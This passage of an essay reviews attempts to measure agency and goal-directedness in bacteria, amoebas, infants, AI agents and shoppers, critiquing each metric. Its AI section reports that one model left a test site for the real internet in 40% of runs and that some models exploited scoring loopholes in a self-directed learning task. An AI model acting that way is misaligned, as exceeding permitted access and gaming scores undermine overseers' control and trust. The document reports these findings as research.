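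Several measures of agency could meet the first demand. A clockwork mouse that always runs left may look just like a real mouse on a trial with the cheese on the left. But in the corridor where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, it finds the cheese only half the time over many trials, so its MEG for getting cheese is 0, lower than that of the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test could distinguish an animal that uses information to survive from an object that merely lasts. López-Díaz and Gershenson's third measure could also work, if disrupting the internal states that stand for possible futures made an organism worse at dealing with new situations.

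Other measures don't meet even this demand. Empowerment is the same for a working thermostat and one with crossed wires. The free energy principle, on its broadest reading, covers everything that persists, so there is no system without a goal left to compare against. Kagan and colleagues' classes can separate adaptive systems from fixed ones, but a system can adapt without adapting towards a goal.

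The second demand is much harder to meet. If we give the clockwork mouse a cheese sensor, it can find the cheese every time and score higher than the real mouse. Its gears and sensor fully explain what it does. If neurons and muscles fully explain what the real mouse does, MEG fails the second demand for both mice, and so does any other score calculated from physical behaviour. Temperature would fail too, since the motion of molecules is enough to explain why a hot spoon burns. This suggests that the second demand is too strict for a measure of agency, though it may still matter to someone who believes that goals are more than physical organisation.

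Froese and colleagues do believe this, and their irruption theory makes a prediction they call speculative. When behaviour has a goal, they expect the body's internal processes to become less predictable and to produce entropy faster. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare two movements that require the same effort, only one of which has a goal. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the entropy a behaviour produces from that of metabolism and perception. Even if the goal-directed movement produced more entropy, the excess might come from heightened attention, which physiologists could try to explain without mentioning goals.

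## Measurements on cells and animals

Experimenters have already measured some of what the word "agency" covers in bacteria, amoebas, flatworms and people, whether or not the word proves useful to biologists. The most careful of these measurements are of bacteria moving up a chemical gradient.

### A hundredth of a bit per second

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) asked how much information an *E. coli* cell gets about its surroundings as it swims, and how well it uses that information.

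A small amount of information can make a large difference. For example, a walker who wants to go north along a straight road might take each step north or south on the advice of an unreliable guide. If the guide is right 55% of the time, each piece of advice carries only 0.007 bits, but the walker still moves an average of 10 steps north for every 100 taken. If the guide is right 60% of the time, the advice carries about four times as much information (0.029 bits) and the walker moves twice as far north (20 steps), so progress grows with the square root of the information.

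Mattingly and colleagues derived a similar rule for a swimming cell by considering every way it could adjust its tumbling to what it has sensed, and finding the fastest:

v/v₀ ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / 12D)

Here v is the cell's average speed up the gradient, v₀ is its swimming speed, I is the rate at which it uses information, in bits per second, and D is how quickly random jostling turns it off course. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell tumbles. It is about 0.53 for a typical cell.

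Measuring I is difficult because the cell's own swimming causes the changes it senses. Swimming and sensing would be correlated even in a cell that did not respond to what it sensed, and plain mutual information would include that correlation. The team therefore counted only the information that flows from the signal to the cell's response. This measure is closely related to the directed information in Abel and colleagues' definition of plasticity, so the experiment comes close to measuring that quantity in a real organism.

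They stuck cells to glass and changed the concentration of an attractant by 10% within about a tenth of a second. Fluorescent proteins showed how an enzyme between the receptors and the motors responded, in 442 cells. In another 262 cells, at a constant concentration, they measured how much the enzyme's activity fluctuated by itself. Tracks of free-swimming cells supplied the last ingredient, how quickly the concentration changes during a real swim. The result was

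I = 0.22 × g² bits per second

where g is the steepness of the gradient, roughly the fraction by which the concentration rises per millimetre. If it rises by about a fifth per millimetre, the cell gets 0.009 bits per second. It needs nearly two minutes to collect a single bit, and in that time it makes about a hundred runs. For most of its decisions, then, it has almost no idea whether it is heading the right way.

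Cells in such a gradient climbed at just under 4% of their swimming speed. The maximum possible with the information they had was just under 6%, so they reached 66% of the limit (± 5 percentage points). This ratio is the same in every shallow gradient, because the speed and the limit are both proportional to the steepness. Unlike Rovelli's thermodynamic bound on choice, this limit is tight enough to explain why the bacterium doesn't climb faster.

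### Efficient or wasteful

The same group then asked why the cells get so little information. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had argued that the random arrival of molecules at a cell's surface limits what it can sense, and that bacteria come close to this limit. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much information a perfect counter of arriving molecules would get. In shallow gradients, real cells got at most about 1.4% of that. In the published version, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (2026), the group again attributes the loss to noise in the cell's own signalling. In the steepest gradient they considered, the share rose to about 10%, but mainly because the perfect counter had less additional information left to gain.

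The bacterium's 66% and 1% efficiency figures are both correct because they compare different things. The 66% figure compares the cell's speed with the best speed possible given the information it has, while the 1% figure compares that information with what was available at its surface. The gap in information also affects speed less than the 1% figure suggests. By the square-root rule, a hundredfold gain in information raises the limit on speed only tenfold, and *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) reports that the ideal cell in the group's simulations climbed only a few times faster than a real one.

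Endres also doubts that climbing gradients precisely is all that matters to a bacterium. Noise makes some runs unusually long, which may help cells explore when food is patchy. If so, some of the apparent waste serves a different goal.

Neither percentage is a suitable measure of how much agency a cell has. A cell with hardly any sensors could score 100% on the first by making perfect use of the little information it gets. The information rate is a better candidate, but it falls to zero where there is no gradient, just as the mouse's MEG fell to zero without cheese. The coefficient of 0.22 avoids this problem because it describes how a typical cell responds to one attractant at one background concentration, much as a heat capacity describes a material whether or not anyone is heating it.

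### Orders of magnitude better than chance

The limit on climbing speed applies only to cells that run and tumble. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a score for any living thing with a problem to solve:

K = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's search)

An organism that searches no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra point means the search uses a tenth as much of some resource. That resource could be energy, but it is time in both worked examples. K is similar to Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which is also the logarithm of how long a random search would take.

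Their first case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards the source of a chemical signal. By their figures, it covers 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in 100 seconds. Without a signal, it wanders like a diffusing particle, with a diffusion coefficient D of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. They estimate the time for a blind search as L²/D, where L is the distance, which gives 250 to about 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. An amoeba following a signal is therefore 150 to 200 times faster, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

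Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common formula, L²/2D, halves the blind time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. They consider this a small change and a sign that the measure is robust.

I don't think it is. L²/2D is the average time a particle on a line takes to wander a distance L from its start in either direction, but the amoeba has to reach one particular place. How long that takes by luck depends on how much room there is to get lost in. Suppose the food is at one end of a narrow channel, 100 micrometres from the amoeba, and the other end is closed. For a channel of length W, the average blind time is L(2W − L)/2D:

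| Length of channel | Blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 2.1–2.8 hours | 1.9–2.0 |
| 1 mm | 40–53 hours | 3.2–3.3 |
| 1 cm | 17–23 days | 4.2–4.3 |

In an endless channel the average is infinite, and so is K. If the signal reaches the amoeba equally well in all of these channels, the amoeba behaves the same way and takes the same 100 seconds in each. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind searcher to face the same problem as the organism, so they could say that a longer channel is a harder problem, but then K mostly measures the size of the space being searched.

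The figure of 100 seconds is also doubtful. Elsewhere they describe the amoeba as pushing out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each protrusion moved the cell forward by the protrusion's full length, the journey would take 500 seconds, and their original formula would give a K of about 1.5.

In their second case, K depends almost entirely on the baseline. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most flatworms within three days, but by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed the right combination of ten of these genes, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about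 21.

They call this conservative, but nobody knows whether the number is ten. For the same worm, new head and 37 days, the same arithmetic gives a K of about 8.6 with five genes and about 0.1 with two, which is hardly better than chance.

Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is "only as good as the null model", and argue that its virtue is to make such assumptions explicit, which it does. Comparing two organisms on the same problem would also be safe, because the blind time cancels out. But the result is then just the logarithm of the ratio of the organisms' own times, which can be calculated by timing them.

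### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure two traits that philosophers had long treated as marks of a goal. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. Plasticity, which here has nothing to do with Abel and colleagues' quantity, is the ability to find the way from different starting points. Their scores are

persistence = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

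plasticity = 1 / slope

G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would go towards the goal by chance. The slope is how much longer the path gets for each extra unit of starting distance. A random mover has a persistence of 0, and one that moves straight towards its goal scores 1 on both measures.

They tried this on recordings of *E. coli* in a channel with attractant at one end, noting each cell's position every half second. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Most of the other stretches gave about 0.04. To measure plasticity, they had to draw a finishing line across the channel. One line gave a plasticity of 0.71, and another, nearer the attractant, gave 0.50.

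They also asked a person to search 40 times for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 grid units from the source, and tended to be highest within about four units, where the person could feel the warmth. Plasticity was only 0.18.

The person therefore scores higher than the bacterium on persistence and lower on plasticity. Lee and McShea sensibly refuse to rank the two, because the tasks were so different, but they do conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. That may well be true, but the difference in tasks also weakens the evidence for it. The bacteria had a gradient to follow throughout the channel, while the person spent much of the search feeling nothing. The plasticity score also excluded any bacterium that didn't reach the line while the camera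 was following it, which favours short paths.

Persistence also depends on what counts as one move. The walker whose guide is right 55% of the time has a persistence of 0.10 if we record every step. If we look only once every 101 steps, the walker has moved north about 84% of the time, and persistence rises to about 0.69, because the random errors partly cancel while the bias adds up. Half a second of swimming doesn't obviously correspond to one grid step of a finger, so the 0.04 and the 0.47 aren't on a common scale.

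McShea has since separated goal-directedness from agency. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea hold that a system is goal-directed if something larger guides it, as gravity guides a falling rock, and that it is an agent to the extent that the guidance comes from inside it. A system with more nested levels of control generally has more agency, so a beetle has more than a bacterium and a person has more than a beetle. Even a hurricane has a little agency, because its rotation shapes its eye.

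On this view, a bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient, because nothing outside is steering it. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that this bacterium eventually starves, and they accept that too much agency is bad for an organism. Their position is consistent, but it concerns independence more than steering towards an outcome. They also don't offer a score. Counting levels would give a ranking at most, and biologists would first have to agree on what counts as a level.

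### The baby and the mobile

A system can also have control without using it or having discovered it. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, looked for the moment when babies discover their control, testing 16 babies aged three to four months. Each baby lay under a mobile that at first stayed still. Then an experimenter turned it from time to time, regardless of what the baby did. Next, for up to six minutes, ribbons connected one of the baby's feet to a sensor so that kicking turned the mobile. Finally, the experimenters detached the ribbons.

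The correlation between the movements of the baby's foot and the mobile was 0.24 when the experimenter controlled the mobile and 0.73 when the baby did. A higher correlation was to be expected when the baby had control, because the apparatus made the mobile follow the foot. The distance the foot travelled is more informative. It averaged 6.4 metres in the first minute of control and 10.1 metres in each baby's most active minute. After the experimenters detached the ribbons, the foot kept moving at 10.3 metres per minute.

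Sloan and colleagues argue that if the turning mobile were simply a reward that stimulated kicking, the kicking should have dropped once the mobile stopped. They think the babies expected a response and were trying to get it back. Their explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since animals often respond more vigorously for a while after a reward stops. The phase with the mobile stopped lasted only about a minute and a half.

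To find the moment of discovery, Sloan and colleagues located the point where each baby's rate of movement rose most steeply. Among the babies whose activity rose enough to count, the steepest rise came early, midway or late, with average increases of 281%, 175% and 151% respectively. One boy, infant 104, nearly doubled his rate of movement about 95 seconds after the ribbons went on. The babies tended to move for about three seconds and then stop for about two. Sloan and colleagues suggest that the pauses matter as much as the kicks, because a baby who never stopped couldn't rule out that the mobile was turning by itself.

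They describe the discovery as a phase transition, like the sudden changes of state that physicists study. Many physical systems fluctuate more as such a change approaches. Some babies' movements did too, but Infant 104's fluctuated less and less. If either more or less fluctuation can count as a sign of a transition, the claim is hard to test. Any uneven record also has a steepest rise somewhere, so it would help to compare these babies with others who spent the full six minutes watching a mobile they didn't control.

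Still, the design separates the control a baby has over the mobile from what the baby has learned about that control, a distinction empowerment does not make. The baby's empowerment rose as soon as the ribbons went on and fell to zero when they came off, because it describes only what the ribbons made possible. The kicking is evidence of what the babies had learned. Infant 104's behaviour changed a minute and a half after the ribbons went on, and the babies kept kicking after they came off.

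### Which units would travel

Another laboratory could reproduce the bacterial information rate most directly. With the same strain, attractant, background concentration and temperature, it should find about 0.22 bits per second for each unit of squared steepness, without needing a hypothetical blind searcher for comparison. It could also reproduce a persistence score by using the same channel and half-second step, but it couldn't convert that score to another step without knowing more about how the cells swim. The infant study reports results in seconds and metres per minute, and its movement data and analysis scripts are public. These units suit measurements of kicking, but nobody has shown how to convert them into units of agency. Anyone can recalculate K for the flatworm, but they would have to use the same assumption about genes.

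Reproducible units don't remove the need for a goal. Lee and McShea say that the experimenter has to know where the goal is, and K can't be calculated without a target because neither search could end. Mattingly and colleagues rely on a goal twice in their work on bacteria, by judging the cell on how fast it climbs and by counting only the information relevant to climbing. The steepest rise in a baby's kicking can be found without specifying a goal, but calling that rise a discovery assumes that the baby wants the mobile to turn.

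The 2021 bacterial experiment shows how much the choice can matter. *E. coli* can't digest the attractant it used, as Lee and McShea note of their own recordings. The cells climbed towards the chemical at 66% of their limit, but a score based on survival, such as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's, would have been close to zero in the same device because the chemical couldn't feed them.

The 66% may still be some evidence that climbing is the right goal to ascribe, since a cell built for another task would be unlikely to come so close to the limit for climbing. An experimenter could test this by deriving the limit for a different task, such as staying at a fixed concentration, and seeing whether the same cells fall much further short of it.

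## Measurements on AI systems

Researchers have compared how well an AI program does a task with how well it could have done with the skills it has, just as Mattingly and colleagues compared a bacterium's climbing speed with its limit. This separates capability, what a system can do, from goal-directedness, which here means how far the system uses that capability for a given end.

### Skills and their use

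Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, expressed the comparison as a score:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

"Actual" is the program's average result, and "random" is the average result of acting at random. "Full use" is the result expected from a program with the same skills that used them fully. A program that fully uses its skills scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

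They tested language models (programs that generate text) in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It isn't told the heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. The readings have a random error of about 10%, so averaging four of them halves the typical error.

To estimate the result expected from full use, Everitt and colleagues first measured each model's errors on a separate task, estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. They used the average over 10,000 simulated towers as their estimate.

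In an invented example, the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The tallest two-block tower is 18 cm, and a random pair averages 16 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17.8 cm and the model's real towers average 17.2 cm, the model scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that is worse at measuring might average 17 cm both in the simulation and in reality. It would score 1, even though its towers are shorter.

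Changing the unit or zero point of the results doesn't affect the score, so the gap between chance and full use provides the kind of unit that scores based on average utility lacked. But this unit differs for each system and task. If two models both score 0.67, that shows only that they left the same share of their own potential unused.

In the second task, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combines all of this with unknown heights.

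Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and on the two tasks that involved measuring, the margin of error was too wide to tell whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so.

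The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait. This order differed from their ranking by ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given plan, but when it also had to make the plan, it did no better than the others, so its score was low. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what full use of its abilities would have produced.

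Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this adjustment could in theory handle some of their awkward cases, such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move. For the stone, full use and chance give the same result, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which seems better than calling the stone fully goal-directed.

A more practical problem is that the test of skill also requires some effort. If a model made little effort on the single-block test too, the test would underestimate its skills and its score would be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. The shortfalls they found suggest that this assumption is at least partly true, but a model that made equally little effort on every task could still score 1.

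There may also be a less psychological explanation for the shortfalls. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several of them into one prompt. In results from October 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy on hard science questions when it got ten at once. Across the models and question sets they analysed, the reasoning a model generated for each question shrank roughly as

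reasoning per question ∝ k^(−0.54)

where k is the number of questions and −0.54 is the median exponent. With ten questions, each gets about 29% of its usual reasoning. The models cut easy and hard questions by about the same proportion, and the questions that normally took the most reasoning suffered most. Someone who was saving effort sensibly would have cut the easy ones first.

This looks more like bad budgeting than reluctance. Everitt and colleagues' formula counts both as unused capability, so it can show that a model isn't using its skills but not why. Their four tasks also haven't been a standard test for newer models, so the scores from spring 2025 provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

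### Empowerment of language-model agents

Empowerment doesn't require a stated goal, but it is difficult to calculate for a program that browses the web. There are far too many possible web pages to list, and two differently worded descriptions may refer to the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces an estimator called EELMA to address both problems.

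EELMA first converts text into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Neural networks then learn to pick out what the agent really observed later from a set that also contains observations from other runs. They do this once knowing the agent's current observation and its action, and once knowing only the observation. The estimate is

empowerment ≈ average of [score(later | now, action) − score(later | now)]

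where each score is higher the better the later observation fits. If knowing the action doesn't help, the difference is about zero. Unlike the original definition, this one depends on how the agent actually behaves. Song and colleagues call it effective empowerment.

The researchers could calculate empowerment directly in two simple games, where their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. On three of the four kinds of site, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with success, with quicker successes counting for more. On the shopping site, empowerment was unrelated to success, perhaps because comparing prices was harder than reaching the right page. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

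The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on an imitation of Reddit but had high empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet. In a simulated shop's customer service, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they kept inventing invalid commands, and different commands produced different error messages. This is control over things that don't matter for the task, like the board of useless switches that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues described.

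The score also depends on the agents' tasks. Song and colleagues gave the agents many different goals but left the goals out of the estimator's data. An agent that reliably follows instructions therefore takes different actions from the same page, with different results, and scores well. If it had only one goal and always chose the same best action, it would score zero, as the reliable thermostat did. The correlation with success may therefore partly reflect how varied the instructions were.

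One promising use is spotting moments when an agent gains control. When GPT-4o had to find a username and password before it could manage a shop, entering valid details averaged 0.27 bits and entering invalid ones averaged −0.09. The true value can't be negative, so the negative score must come from estimation error. An error of a tenth of a bit is large, since the same estimator gave whole agents only about 0.2 to 0.3 bits in the games.

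### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A program that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time. A program with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the separate runs scatter around that average.

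Suppose two programs try repeatedly to fix a software bug, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. The first program fails the same two tests every time. Its error is 0.2, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second program fails two tests chosen at random each time. It passes each test 80% of the time, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its error is also 0.2, but its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

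Hägele and colleagues used this version for software bugs and a similar one for multiple-choice questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. In every setting, the errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the team also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were again more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

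*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains that comparison differently. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear with any model.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

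Some of the rise in error-incoherence with size could come from the formula itself. If each test fails at random with probability p, then bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. A program that reduces its failures from 20% to 2% therefore goes from 0.8 to 0.98, even though its errors are no less random. This can't explain the effect of task length, because programs usually fail more on longer tasks, which would lower the score.

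The LessWrong writer RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A model with almost no errors can still count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. Replying to the post, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also stressed that they were measuring the makeup of errors, not their number.

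Consistent errors aren't necessarily signs of a goal, either, because a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time. To tell a wrong goal from a gap in knowledge, an experimenter would need a separate test of capability like the one Everitt and colleagues used.

### Task length and success rates

The best-known measurements of AI agents measure their success at tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task METR expects it to complete half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes. One of the measure's developers, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that the time horizon isn't how long an AI can work independently. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months before that post, but we can't tell from this growth whether the models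 were using more of their skills or had more skills.

Small differences in success rate at each stage also become larger over long tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports that, on multi-stage computer tasks in November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed each stage about 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. Over six stages, those rates give success rates of 0.88⁶ ≈ 46% and 0.74⁶ ≈ 16%. If we treated success as agency, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have nearly three times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash on six-stage tasks but only 1.2 times as much on single stages.

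### Where the program ends

A bacterium's membrane marks its boundary, but it's not obvious where an AI agent's boundary is. The language model only generates text. A surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, controls what text the model sees, runs its commands, and determines when to retry or stop. In the block experiment, a few lines of code that repeated every measurement ten times would have made up for Gemini 1.5 Pro's hasty measurements and improved the towers without any change to the model.

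The scaffold can greatly change a model's benchmark score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a software benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with another. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue that among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model.

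*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In a November 2026 analysis of another software benchmark, the model accounted for 53% of the differences in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular pairing for 9%. But the analysis included weak models as well as strong ones, which makes the model's share larger. Also, 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold, so it's hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

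Better data would help. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) used a benchmark in which each model had run with about three scaffolds on average. Its estimates of the models' own ability correlated at 0.974 with their ability when they all used the same scaffold. Researchers could therefore separate the model's contribution to success from the scaffold's fairly well, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't try the same with goal-directedness.

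The boundary could also include several models, and a group can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes a test in which several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave probabilities for different outcomes of the same event. Each model's forecasts were adjusted to add up properly, but in results from May 2026 the combined forecasts were inconsistent in 97.8% of cases. The inconsistencies were about 39% smaller on average than with weaker models.

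Philosophers and lawyers have proposed other boundaries. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six candidates for what an AI "self" might be: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a single running instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or the whole scaffolded system. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether a stable persona could be the individual, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the question of which of two copies of an agent would be the original.

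What these measurements show depends on what counts as the agent. Hägele and colleagues compared many separate runs of one model. They found one agent that behaves inconsistently if the agent is the set of weights, or many agents that disagree with each other if each run is its own agent. In the second case, each agent might be perfectly consistent from start to finish.

For most practical purposes, the whole deployed program is probably the best thing to measure. The model and scaffold act on the world together, and Zhang and colleagues note that a benchmark score is well defined only for the combination. But a researcher who wants to know how training changed a model has to hold the scaffold fixed.

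### Given goals and exact repeats

Researchers using MEG have to search for a goal when nobody knows what a system is pursuing. With an AI program, they can often write the goal into the instructions. They can also change only the goal, which nobody can do with a bacterium.

But a model may have goals besides the written one. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may also train models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, the model GPT-OSS-20B had to move across a grid to a goal square. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps it had learned from its training text that keys are useful.

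The same researchers partly decoded the model's internal picture of the grid, including roughly where it represented itself and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that picture. This kind of decoding could help with cases like Levine's pizza drone.

Tests that give a model its goals also don't measure how well it chooses goals, and a model could score perfectly on them but still choose badly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let people and models decide what to practise. People mostly learned broadly and moved on to new things, while some models exploited loopholes in the scoring and others did poorly throughout.

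*Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of criteria and metrics, includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari for grading how firmly a program holds on to a goal. At level 0 a system only reacts, at level 1 it can restate its goal but is easily diverted, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short period. The scale is only ordinal, so it ranks systems without measuring how far apart the levels are.

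The biggest advantage of AI programs is that experimenters can restart them from exactly the same state. They can't do this with a mouse, because it remembers the last trial, and a second mouse is a different animal. Hägele and colleagues could therefore get 320 independent answers to each question from o4-mini. When they averaged the answers in groups, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size and the bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts.

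Even so, the experimenter controls some of what they are measuring. Many language models have a setting called temperature, which works like the temperature in the Boltzmann formula. Near zero, the model almost always picks its most probable next piece of text. If we set the temperature to zero and keep the prompt the same, nearly all the variation between runs disappears, and error-incoherence falls towards zero. The model's weights don't change, so its error-incoherence is meaningful only for a stated temperature.

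## Measurements on consumers, firms and markets

Economists can test whether a shopper's choices contradict each other, even though they can't restart the shopper from the same state, as researchers can with an AI program. Paul Samuelson introduced the first version of this test in 1938. Economists don't have to name a goal in advance, because they are checking whether any goal at all could account for the choices.

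### Contradictory purchases

Suppose a shopper buys bread and cheese in two different weeks:

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | $10 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 bread, 5 cheese | $12 | $8 |

In week 1, the shopper bought the first basket when they could have had the second and a dollar in change, so they seem to prefer the first. In week 2, they bought the second when they could have had the first and four dollars in change. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, no utility function fits both choices. Economists call this way of inferring preferences from choices revealed preference.

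Over many purchases, contradictions can also form longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it contains no contradictory cycle, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains. A shopper whose purchases contain no contradictory cycle therefore can't fail any other test of consistency on the same purchases.

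Afriat later turned this pass-or-fail test into an index. We count A as preferred to B at level e only if

cost of B ≤ e × amount spent on A

and look for the largest e, up to 1, at which the contradictions vanish. In the example, once the budgets shrink by slightly more than 10%, the shopper can no longer afford the second basket in week 1. The index is therefore 0.9. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls it the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality.

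The index is a share of the budget, so unlike β, it doesn't depend on the units of utility. But the score varies with the test. If prices never change, even random purchases score 1, because the choices can't contradict each other. Adding purchases to the data can lower the score but never raise it.

### Dutch households

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) applied the index to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, at exchange rates that varied from round to round. A computer then picked one round and one account at random, and the person received €0.25 for each point in that account.

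The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, although they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

The scores also predicted household wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 15–19% more wealth. This is a correlation, and some unmeasured trait may explain it. Still, it's impressive that 25 choices about points predict wealth, which reflects years of financial decisions.

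A perfect score doesn't require good decisions, however. Someone who puts every point in the same account scores 1, because they behave as if only that account mattered. That is a mistake in this experiment, since the accounts are equally likely to pay and the other one is often cheaper. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each choice with the accounts swapped and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733. This check works only because the experimenters knew that the two accounts should be interchangeable.

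A system can also get a perfect score without pursuing anything, because the index measures consistency. A one-line program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods scores 1 over any number of purchases.

Economists can use a stricter test on firms, because they usually test for a particular goal, such as profit. Hal Varian described such a test in 1984. If a firm maximises profit and its technology stays the same, no production plan it uses in another year would have earned more at this year's prices than the plan it chose this year. Suppose a bakery sells bread at $3 a loaf and pays each worker $100 a day. It makes 200 loaves a day with four workers, for a profit of $200. The next year, wages rise to $120, and it makes 260 loaves with five workers. At the first year's wages, that plan would have earned $280. So the bakery wasn't maximising profit in the first year, unless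 it didn't yet know how to make 260 loaves with five workers.

### Language models as shoppers

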